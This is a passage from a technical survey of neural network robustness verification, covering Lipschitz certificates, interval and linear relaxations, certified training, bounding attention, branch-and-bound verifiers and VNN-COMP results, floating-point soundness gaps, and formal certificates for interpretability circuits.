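According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to these. *LipShiFT* (2025) comes fairly close, with 63.2% certified at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, but its vision transformer variant replaces attention with shifts.

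### The product bound as a training constraint

Because the product bound is so loose on ordinary networks, most research on Lipschitz-constrained training has turned to more elaborate bounds. Kuang and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary. A large network can compute nearly the same function with many different sets of weights, some of which have a much lower product bound. Penalizing the bound during training can move the network toward those weights with little loss in task performance.

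Minimizing the product bound provably makes it tight in a simplified case, a stack of purely linear layers whose product must be the identity matrix. The true Lipschitz constant is then 1, and the weights that minimize the bound are exactly those for which the bound also equals 1.

For real tasks, the training loss includes a penalty on the product bound, and the penalty's weight increases whenever the bound exceeds its target. A pair of functions, cos z and sin z, replaces ReLU. As z changes, the point (cos z, sin z) moves around a circle at the same speed as z, so the activation never shrinks a small change and, unlike ReLU, cannot stop responding to its input.

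On MNIST, this method had the lowest training loss at seven of ten target bounds from 10 to 100. A competitor did better at the three strictest. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, so the advantage did not carry over to new images. The new activation also matters, because with ReLU instead, the same penalty at a target of 10 gave more than seven times the training loss of Sandwich, a method that builds a semidefinite bound into its layers. At a target of 100, it gave a lower loss than Sandwich.

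Newhouse and colleagues provide independent support. They trained two small ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, both to about 45% accuracy. One had a product bound of 7,619. The other, trained with a different optimizer and limits on its weight norms, had a bound of 15 and kept more of its accuracy under attack. Their results on web text show that the approach has not yet worked for a capable transformer.

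### Certificates that fail in practice

A certificate's reliability depends on the value used for L. Many programs estimate the spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues recommend a method that approaches the norm from above.

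They also describe flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a well-known method for training certifiable classifiers. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more of the test set than that certified percentage allows.

Correct code can still issue false certificates, because the network rounds its numbers and the looseness of the bound does not always absorb the errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program that itself computes exactly. Someone who controls the network's weights can make the program issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray's own method, which includes a bound on the network's rounding errors, rejected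 every certificate that a counterexample refuted and took only milliseconds per input.

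## Bounds passed from layer to layer

A Lipschitz bound reduces each layer to one number, its largest stretching factor. A more detailed certificate tracks which values each layer can produce. It starts with a set containing the inputs of interest, finds a second set containing everything the first layer can output from that set, and repeats this step for each layer up to the logits. If the right class has the highest logit everywhere in the final set, the network classifies every input in the first set correctly.

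These sets usually have a simple shape, such as a box, so they also contain values that the network can't produce. The extra values never make a certificate false, but they can make it vacuous.

### Intervals

Interval propagation uses boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each neuron:

1. Describe the input box by its center c and its radius r, with one entry per input.
2. A linear layer Wx + b turns these into the center Wc + b and the radius |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs.
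3. For ReLU, apply the function to the lower and upper limits.

Consider the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1), with x between −1 and 1. The neurons' inputs lie in [−1, 1] and [−1.1, 0.9], so their activations lie in [0, 1] and [0, 0.9]. Subtracting the second range from the first bounds the output between 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 and 1 − 0 = 1. The true range is 0 to 0.1, so the computed interval is 19 times too wide.

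To output 1, the network would need a first activation of 1, which requires x = 1, and a second activation of 0, which requires x to be at most 0.1. No x satisfies both, but the boxes do not record that both neurons receive the same x. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) treats the copying of x as a separate step, which shows where this information is lost. The pairs (x, x) form a diagonal line, but the smallest box around that line is a square, which includes impossible pairs such as (1, −1).

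### Linear relaxations

Linear relaxations bound each neuron by linear functions of its input, so the final bound can still depend on x. Suppose a neuron's input v lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, ReLU(v) = v, and if u is at most 0, ReLU(v) = 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and the smallest convex region around its graph is a triangle:

ReLU(v) ≥ 0, ReLU(v) ≥ v, ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

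CROWN, a widely used method, replaces the two lower lines with a single line λv, where λ is between 0 and 1. To find an upper bound on the output, it works backward from the last layer, replacing each neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if it is negative. The result is a linear function of the network's input, and its maximum over a box is easy to compute.

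In the two-neuron network, the upper line for the first neuron is (x + 1)/2 and the lower line for the second is λ(x − 0.1). So

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − λ(x − 0.1).

A common rule sets λ to 0 when |l| is larger than u, as it is for the second neuron. The bound is then (x + 1)/2, which reaches 1 at x = 1, so it is no better than the interval bound. With λ = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.55. For the lower bound, the best slope for the first neuron is 0.45, which gives a bound of −0.45. Some versions of CROWN search for good slopes.

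The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines and finds the extreme outputs by linear programming. It also gives an output range of −0.45 to 0.55, and no method that relaxes each neuron separately can do better on this network. The upper bound comes from x = 0.1, where the triangles allow the first activation to be 0.55 and the second to be 0. The relaxation uses the same x for both neurons, but it lets their errors vary independently.

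Zonotopes also keep track of shared inputs. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₖgₖ, with every ε between −1 and 1,

where c is the center and the g's are fixed vectors. Linear layers map zonotopes to zonotopes exactly. For an unstable ReLU neuron, the usual method keeps a multiple of the neuron's input and adds a new ε to cover the error. The activations of the two-neuron network become

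0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε₁ and 0.45x + 0.2025 + 0.2475ε₂.

When we subtract them, most of the x terms cancel but the two errors add up. The output range is −0.5 to 0.595, slightly wider than the triangle relaxation's.

We can get the exact answer by relaxing both neurons together. As x varies, the points (x, first activation, second activation) trace a curve, and we take the smallest convex set that contains it. A linear function has the same maximum and minimum on this set as on the curve, so the output range is exactly 0 to 0.1. But such sets take a great deal of computation for layers with many neurons.

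### How the losses grow with depth

We can make a deeper network by connecting several copies of f, with 20f(x) − 1 from each copy as the input to the next. Since f(x) ranges from 0 to 0.1, 20f(x) − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, which is the input range of f. The true output range is therefore 0 to 0.1 for any number of copies.

| Copies of f | Intervals | Triangle relaxation | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
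| 1 | −0.9 to 1 | −0.45 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 2 | −18.9 to 19 | −4.95 to 5.05 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 3 | −378.9 to 379 | −49.95 to 50.05 | 0 to 0.1 |

With each copy, the interval bounds grow by a factor of about 20 and the triangle bounds by 10. (Small unexplained terms in a model's weights can compound in a similar way.)

Interval bounds can grow like this even without ReLU. For example, a layer might map (a, b) to ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). Applying it twice returns (a, b), so 20 such layers leave every input unchanged. But each layer makes the intervals √2 times as wide, so after 20 layers they are 1,024 times too wide. Linear relaxations and zonotopes avoid this loss because they handle linear layers exactly.

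### Combining certificates for separate modules

One can also certify a network's modules separately. In the assume-guarantee form, the certificate for module i proves that every input in an assumed set Aᵢ gives an output in a guaranteed set Gᵢ. If each Gᵢ lies inside Aᵢ₊₁, the certificates together prove that every input in A₁ gives a final output in the last module's guaranteed set. Layer-by-layer propagation is the special case in which each module is a single layer and Aᵢ₊₁ equals Gᵢ.

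The copies of f show how this can fail. Suppose we have a certificate that the second copy outputs values between 0 and 0.1 for any input between −1 and 1. The first copy's outputs always lie in that input range, but interval analysis can prove only that they lie between −19 and 19, so we can't apply the certificate. We then have to prove a new one that assumes a wider range of inputs, and its guarantee will usually be weaker.

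Engineers can choose the interface between two components first and build both to fit it, but training adjusts all the layers together to reduce the final error, so the values that pass between two learned modules can form a complicated set. The later module only has to work on values that occur, and may behave differently on the other values that a simple bounding set would include. In a transformer, each block also adds to the residual stream, so a box (a separate range for each coordinate) at the next module has to allow for all the earlier contributions adding up, even if they always cancel.

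Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with two modules. The first can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). The second computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on every pair the first can produce but 0 at (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first module's outputs also contains (1, 1), so we can't use such a set to prove a lower bound above 0 on the second module's output. Splitting the inputs into cases and using a separate convex set for each avoids this problem.

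### Limits of convex relaxations

These losses may depend on how a network computes its function. The function f, for example, has another form,

f(x) = 0.1 − ReLU(0.1 − ReLU(x)).

Here the intervals are [0, 1] after the inner ReLU, [−0.9, 0.1] after the subtraction, and [0, 0.1] after the outer ReLU and at the output. The output interval is exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses this construction to show that every non-decreasing piecewise linear function of one variable can be computed by a network for which interval bounds are exact.

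Other functions have no such network. Mirman and colleagues consider three points on a line, with 0 in one class and −2 and 2 in the other. A network with one hidden layer can correctly classify everything less than 1 away from each point, but interval propagation cannot certify all of these radii for any ReLU network, whatever its size. The network's output has to be 0 at −1 and 1, where the class changes. They prove that if a network has the same output at two points, there is a smaller interval strictly between them whose interval bound includes that output, so the certificate around 0 fails at some radius below 1.

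Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function and any ε > 0, some network has interval bounds within ε of the true range on every box. So despite the theorem, intervals can certify some network on all three points at a radius of 0.99, although, as with universal approximation, training may not find such a network.

Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. If more than eight points are spaced 2 apart and alternate between the classes, intervals cannot certify a radius of 0.5 around every point.

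With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on the maximum function. One network for it is

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

The network y + ReLU(x − y) computes max(x, y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the input to the ReLU lies between −1 and 1. The triangle's upper line then gives the bound y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact bounds on every box under a relaxation that treats neurons separately, even though evaluating the function at two corners of the box gives the exact bounds.

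Relaxing several neurons together solves the problem for the maximum function, but not in general. Mao and colleagues prove that for any convex relaxation that treats a whole layer jointly, there are networks on which its error is arbitrarily large. The same holds for relaxations that treat up to a fixed fraction of the layers jointly, as long as the fraction is below 1. Mao and colleagues also show that every ReLU network has an equivalent version that the best whole-layer relaxation bounds exactly. But building that version requires already knowing the exact bounds, because the construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range.

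These theorems rule out a convex relaxation that is exact on every network, but they don't establish how loose the bounds are on any particular trained model.

### Training networks to be easy to bound

Certified training adjusts a network's weights to make the bounds tight. In the basic form, each step encloses an image in a box, propagates intervals to the logits, and computes the worst margin those intervals allow. This margin is the lower bound on the correct class's logit minus the highest upper bound on any other logit. The training loss uses this margin instead of the actual one, so it is an upper bound on the loss any attack within the box could cause.

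Networks trained with intervals usually do best, even though other relaxations are tighter. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), earlier research attributes this to the training loss, which tighter relaxations make less continuous and harder to minimize. Training with intervals also tightens the networks' interval bounds.

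Interval training on its own lowers ordinary accuracy considerably. Adversarial training, which trains on images that an attack has altered to cause errors, lowers it less, but the resulting networks are hard to certify. Newer methods therefore combine the two. One of them, CC-IBP, uses the margin

(1 − α) · (margin on the attacked image) + α · (worst margin from intervals),

with α between 0 and 1. The resulting loss may be lower than the true worst case, but this doesn't affect the guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the network after training.

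*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) improved CC-IBP by also training the network to imitate the internal activations of an adversarially trained one. The table shows the results for seven-layer convolutional networks. The radius is the amount by which every color value may change at once, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that stay correctly classified under a standard set of strong attacks.

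| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |

Like the Lipschitz certificates for images, these certificates are informative. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, better verification of the same network could add at most 1.3 points to certified accuracy, because attacks succeed on all the other uncertified images. The network's accuracy limits the result. The adversarially trained teacher network classified 78.2% of unperturbed images correctly, but the verifier could not certify any of the first 500 test images.

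At 2/255, the teacher withstood attacks on 73.3% of images, but the verifier certified it on only 1.2% of the first 500, even with up to ten minutes per image and the ability to split the problem into cases. The verifier certified the student on 64.4% of the same 500 images. The teacher may well be robust on most of the images it classifies correctly under attack, but its weights make that very hard to prove.

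Melis and colleagues instead train the student to match the teacher's output probabilities. In a direct comparison, this gave certified accuracy up to 5.4 points higher than training the student to imitate the teacher's activations.

### Enclosing attention

Attention is harder to bound than ReLU because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values. The softmax adds to the difficulty by making each attention weight depend on all the scores.

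Suppose two tokens always have the same score t, which varies between −2 and 2. Each token then gets a weight of 1/2. But if we keep only the interval for each score, we have to allow for one score being 2 while the other is −2, so we can only bound each weight between 0.018 and 0.982. As in the two-neuron network, the bounds are loose because we treat two quantities as independent when both depend on the same variable.

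*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one step of the problem exactly. Given an interval for each of K token scores and a fixed coefficient for each token, it finds the lowest possible softmax-weighted average of the coefficients. Raising a token's score pulls the average toward that token's coefficient. The average is therefore lowest when tokens with small coefficients have their highest allowed scores and the rest have their lowest. Once the tokens are sorted by coefficient, the method only has to check the K + 1 possible places to divide the list, instead of all 2^K combinations of upper and lower limits.

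The Vertex-Softmax paper proves that no sound method can get a better bound from the score intervals and coefficients alone. In the example with two equal scores, Vertex-Softmax would still return 0.018 as the lowest weight. A better bound would have to use how the scores vary together. Polynomial zonotopes, for instance, can represent products of shared variables.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added this step to CROWN and tested it on small image classifiers with one attention layer. The radius is again the allowed change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

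| Model | Radius | Certified by CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, all digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, with an MLP | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Grayscale CIFAR-10, with an MLP | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The MNIST rows count only images that the model classifies correctly, while the last two rows count all the test images. The models in those two rows have a width of 32, four attention heads, and ordinary accuracies of 70.8% and 34.6%. Their results use the better of the two bounds for each class. The gains are large when softmax is the main source of looseness, as it is in the models that distinguish only 0 from 1. With an MLP after the attention layer, other sources of looseness leave most images uncertified.

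Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the products of queries and keys. If q and k each lie between −1 and 1, their product has two linear upper bounds,

qk ≤ 1 + q − k and qk ≤ 1 − q + k.

An earlier method always used the same one of the two bounds. Taking the smaller bound at each point would be better, but the minimum of two linear functions is not linear. Liu and colleagues write the minimum with a ReLU, as min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), and then relax the ReLU to a line with a slope between 0 and 1, which gives a weighted average of the two bounds. One version of the method picks the slope by a simple rule, and another adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps until the certificate succeeds or time runs out.

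They tested both versions on sentiment classifiers with 1, 2, 3 and 6 layers and a width of 512, and on TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. Each task was to find the largest certified radius around the vector of a single word. On one layer, there was little or no improvement. The optimized version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method's on six layers, and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. On the six-layer model for movie reviews, the optimized version took an average of 16 minutes per task, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier method and 13 seconds for the version with the simple rule.

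For a fixed radius on a three-layer model, the optimized slopes improved the certified margin by only 0.5% on average, while a tighter relaxation of softmax improved it by 1.2%. Using both improved it by 1.6%, so the two refinements can complement each other.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger certified radius may still cover no other word, and suggest combining their method with regions like Casadio and colleagues' boxes around rephrased sentences. Liu and colleagues also leave out the division by the standard deviation in layer normalization, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi test no models with layer normalization. A certificate for GPT-2 would have to bound that division at every layer.

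## Exact verification by splitting into cases

If the output range computed with a relaxation includes a forbidden output, either the network can produce that output or the bound is too loose. Splitting the inputs into cases and bounding each one separately can eventually determine which is true.

### The verification problem

Given a network M, a set of inputs D and a set of forbidden outputs, the verification problem is to decide whether any x in D makes M(x) forbidden. If one does, the verifier returns it as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. If none does, M is guaranteed to avoid the forbidden outputs on all of D. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. Relaxations alone are sound but not complete.

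For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, recall from the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. An algorithm that was fast on every network would therefore prove P = NP. The proof translates logic problems into networks. In 3-SAT, one has to find true or false values for some variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". We can represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1 and use two kinds of neurons:

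- For the clause "a or not b or c", the neuron ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, as long as the inputs are 0 or 1.
- For each variable, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 if a is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities 0. Without the second kind, setting every input to 0.5 would make every clause neuron output 0, whether or not the formula has a solution.

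NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) included 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded in a similar way, and three verifiers solved them all.

### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound:

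1. Bound the output over all of D, usually with a linear relaxation. If the bounds exclude every forbidden output, the property holds.
2. Search for a counterexample with an attack. If the search finds one, the property fails.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and split D into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a relaxation.
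4. Bound each case again, and keep splitting the ones that remain undecided.

Splitting into cases always ends for a ReLU network, because once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear and linear programming gives the exact answer. But n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

Suppose we want to prove that the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1) never outputs more than 0.2 for x between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.55, which is too loose to prove this. The first neuron switches on at x = 0 and the second at x = 0.1, so splitting on both leaves three cases. The fourth combination, with the first neuron off and the second on, is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.1. The output is 0 for x up to 0, x for x between 0 and 0.1, and 0.1 for x of at least 0.1. The output range is therefore exactly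 0 to 0.1.

With the triangle relaxation, the first split is enough. When x ≥ 0, the second activation lies between max(0, x − 0.1) and 0.9x, so f(x) lies between 0.1x and 0.1. Plain intervals fail even after both splits. In the last case, subtracting [0, 0.9] from [0.1, 1] gives [−0.8, 1].

Splitting also keeps the bounds from widening with depth. For three connected copies of f, the triangle relaxation gave a range of −49.95 to 50.05. Only seven of the six neurons' 64 on/off combinations can occur, because the first copy's output is constant in two of its three cases and only the middle case needs further splitting. After those splits, the range is again exactly 0 to 0.1.

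### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track of the latest edition had 3,373 instances, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It builds the conditions from each split into the CROWN bounds, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 92%.

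The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), 2026 | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP), 2025 | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers, 2026 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet classifier, 2025 | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 87.5% |
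| Small vision transformers, 2025 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 62.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 2025 | 138 million | 150,528 | up to 20 min on average | 100% |

The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but it had only 18 instances, and some let only one pixel vary, which probably leaves few neurons unstable. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and use a simpler normalization in place of layer normalization, yet more than a third of their instances remained unresolved. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks, had removed images that a basic relaxation could certify, so a verifier could resolve a larger share of all images than the table suggests. On CIFAR-100, the share of instances resolved rose from 64.5% in 2025 to 80.0% in 2026 with the same time limit.

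The difficulty of verification also depends on how the weights represent a function. One benchmark consists of existing networks rewritten to compute the same functions with more unstable neurons. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of the benchmark.

A simple baseline in the 2026 competition gives an idea of how much splitting adds. It runs an attack and then CROWN with optimized slopes, but never splits. On the collision-avoidance networks, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, while α,β-CROWN, which does split, proved all 139.

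Verification can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to bound. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six such image classifiers on 10,000 images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier left 5% of the 60,000 cases undecided. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, a wide network had higher ordinary accuracy than a narrower one (85.4% against 83.5%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3% against 66.0%). This doesn't show that the wide network is less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. At 8/255, only about 1.3% of the images were left undecided.

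### Wrong answers

The organizers usually don't know the right answer to an instance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and another tool gave 955, which its developer attributes to a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

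The 2025 competition included 50 instances with deliberately hidden counterexamples. CORA wrongly reported proofs for 18 of them and NeuralSAT for 12, most likely because of bugs. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the test.

Another 2025 result shows how often sampling can miss the worst case. SobolBox runs a network on well-spread sample points, searches near the points that gave the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. On the sentence classifiers, where it had only 30 input dimensions to search, it reported that 795 of the 1,080 properties hold. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 and found that only 433 do, so at least 362 of SobolBox's answers were wrong.

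Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. A bug in the verifier would then matter much less, because the checker can be far simpler than the verifier.

### Using several processors

α,β-CROWN normally has to fit a network's weights and the coefficients of its relaxation into the memory of one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of spreading them over two processors.

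The first method divides both the weights and the coefficients. When it was used to bound a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and about 1.07 billion weights, peak memory per processor fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. This test only computed bounds and did no splitting. In deeper networks, the method has to use interval bounds for some neurons, which makes the result looser. On a network with six layers of 256 neurons, the bounds changed by up to 792.

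The second method divides only the weights across processors and assembles each layer's matrix just before using it. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single processor and lowered peak memory by 34–39% on wide MLPs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to complete a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks, which has at most 3.8 million parameters. They found that most of the memory used during branch and bound stores the relaxation's adjustable slopes, and dividing the weights does not reduce that memory. Neither method reduces the number of cases, which is the main obstacle to verifying larger networks.

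### What the verified properties cover

Most of the image benchmarks test whether a classifier gives the same answer throughout a small perturbation ball around a chosen image. A proof for 200 images covers only those 200 balls. This is informative about those images, but hardly anyone needs to know that changes of 1/255 to 200 particular images don't alter a classifier's answer.

In the collision-avoidance benchmark, ACAS Xu, the inputs have a physical meaning. Each of its 45 networks takes five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and advises one aircraft whether and how to turn. One of the ten properties requires that the network not advise that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. D is then the full range of such situations, and engineers already wanted the network to have this property. When researchers first checked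 the properties, some checks took days and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 instances within 116 seconds each. They found that the property fails in 47 instances, so the checks were not trivial.

A proof about a single piece of advice does not show that the aircraft never collide, because that also depends on what happens next. Another benchmark, cersyve, addresses this for simple control tasks with two to six state variables. Its networks include the controller, a model of the physical system, and a learned function that marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that no marked state violates the safety constraints and that every marked state leads to another marked state. If both are true, then by induction a system that starts in a marked state stays safe forever. In 2026, the properties held in six of the 12 instances and failed in the other six. The guarantee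 applies to the real system only to the extent that the model of it is accurate.

A guarantee about a physically meaningful change is still uninformative if it covers only a tiny range. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a robot's camera moves or turns slightly, but a typical movement is only a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN settled 99% of these instances in 2025, but a robot could hardly hold its camera still enough to stay within the verified range.

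### Why language models lack a specification

To verify a language model in the same way, someone would have to define both D and the forbidden outputs.

If D is all strings up to some length, it is far too large to enumerate. At a billion strings per second, running a model on all 10^47 strings of ten tokens would take about 10^38 seconds, more than 10^20 times the age of the universe. For images, branch and bound avoids enumeration because one calculation covers a whole box of similar images. Boxes are less useful for text because most of the vectors in them don't correspond to any sentence. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that verification is feasible only when D has a compact formal description. For example, D could be a regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. "Are you" followed by up to five words and a question mark is such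 a set, but nobody has such a description of every request that could lead to harm.

The forbidden outputs are just as hard to define. Developers want to exclude things like dangerous medical advice, which has no known formula in terms of logits, whereas a particular token is easy to forbid. A second network could be used to check the outputs. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for an image generator that should draw a car at a requested distance. The verifier checks the generator together with a network that estimates the distance from the picture. The proof covers only the estimated distance, so if the estimate is wrong, the property can hold even though the car is in the wrong place.

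Agarwal and colleagues propose to analyse a weighted automaton in place of the model, because algorithms already exist for comparing automata and checking their properties. The route has three steps:

1. Turn attention into a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory. The output of an attention layer is a weighted sum of vectors divided by the sum of the weights, and a recurrent network can update both sums as it reads. (The weights depend on the last token, so it would need separate sums for every possible last token.)
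2. Make a table of the model's outputs, with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. Use the singular value decomposition to find an automaton that approximately reproduces it.
3. Draw samples from the model and test whether its distribution over strings is close to an automaton's.

The third step needs no access to the weights, but it gives a weaker guarantee than branch and bound. Suppose the model's and the automaton's distributions differ by at most ε, summed over all strings. If the automaton never produces a forbidden string, the model produces one with probability at most ε/2. For ε = 0.01 this is 0.5%, and there is also some chance that the test result was wrong. Direct sampling gives a tighter bound for a single property, since 10,000 outputs without a failure lower it to about 0.05%. The automaton's advantage is that one test would support conclusions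 about many properties. Neither approach gives a guarantee for a rare prompt that someone chooses on purpose.

### Exact arithmetic and deployed programs

Most of these proofs apply to networks that compute with exact real numbers. In practice, programs use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 gives 0, while (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

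A proof about the exact network therefore need not hold for the deployed program, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows. To be sound for the deployed program, a verifier has to cover every output that the hardware could produce for each input in D. Szász et al. prove that interval bounds that are correct for the exact network can miss some of these outputs, and argue that covering them all would take much more computation. None of the verifiers they tested was sound in this sense. Running a verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because it still analyses the exact network.

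A mild form of the problem has occurred in the competition. In 2025 the organizers discovered counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Under their strictest rule, they credited one tool with 190 proofs and another with 29 counterexamples on the same 200 CIFAR-100 instances, so at least 19 instances had two contradictory answers that both counted as correct. Rounding may not be the only cause, since the first tool can also use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The 2026 rules specify which software checks counterexamples. This makes the results reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the details of that software.

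One way to close the gap is to bound the rounding errors too, as Murray's method does for Lipschitz certificates. If every deployed logit provably stays within e of its exact value, whatever the order of operations, a proved margin of more than 2e stays positive in the deployed program. Another way is to deploy the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Sums are then exact in any order unless they overflow, and the remaining rounding errors have a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible path to verification that is sound in practice.

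## Certificates for circuits and attention heads

The verifiers in the previous section prove statements about a network's outputs. Researchers who study a network's internals usually claim instead that a small set of its parts, called a circuit, accounts for most of its performance on some task. The parts can be neurons or attention heads. In an image classifier, they can also be filters, each of which detects one small pattern wherever it appears in the image.

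To test a circuit, researchers patch the rest of the network, which means replacing its activations with chosen values. Zero patching uses 0, and mean patching uses each activation's average over a sample of inputs. If the output hardly changes, the circuit is faithful on the inputs tested.

A circuit that matches the network on every tested input may still fail on the next one. In the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1), the circuit made of the first neuron, with the second patched to 0, computes ReLU(x). It agrees with f exactly for every x up to 0.1, but at x = 1 it gives 1 while the network gives 0.1.

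### Faithfulness over a whole region

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines two guarantees that cover infinitely many cases. Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's output for every input in a region, with activations outside the circuit fixed at their patched values. Patching robustness requires the same tolerance for a fixed input, while the activations outside the circuit take any values that the network produces for some input in a region.

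For the second guarantee, take x = 0.05 and the region from 0 to 0.2. The second neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 0.1 there, so the patched output ranges from −0.05 to 0.05. The true output is 0.05, so the circuit is patching-robust for δ = 0.1 but not for any smaller tolerance.

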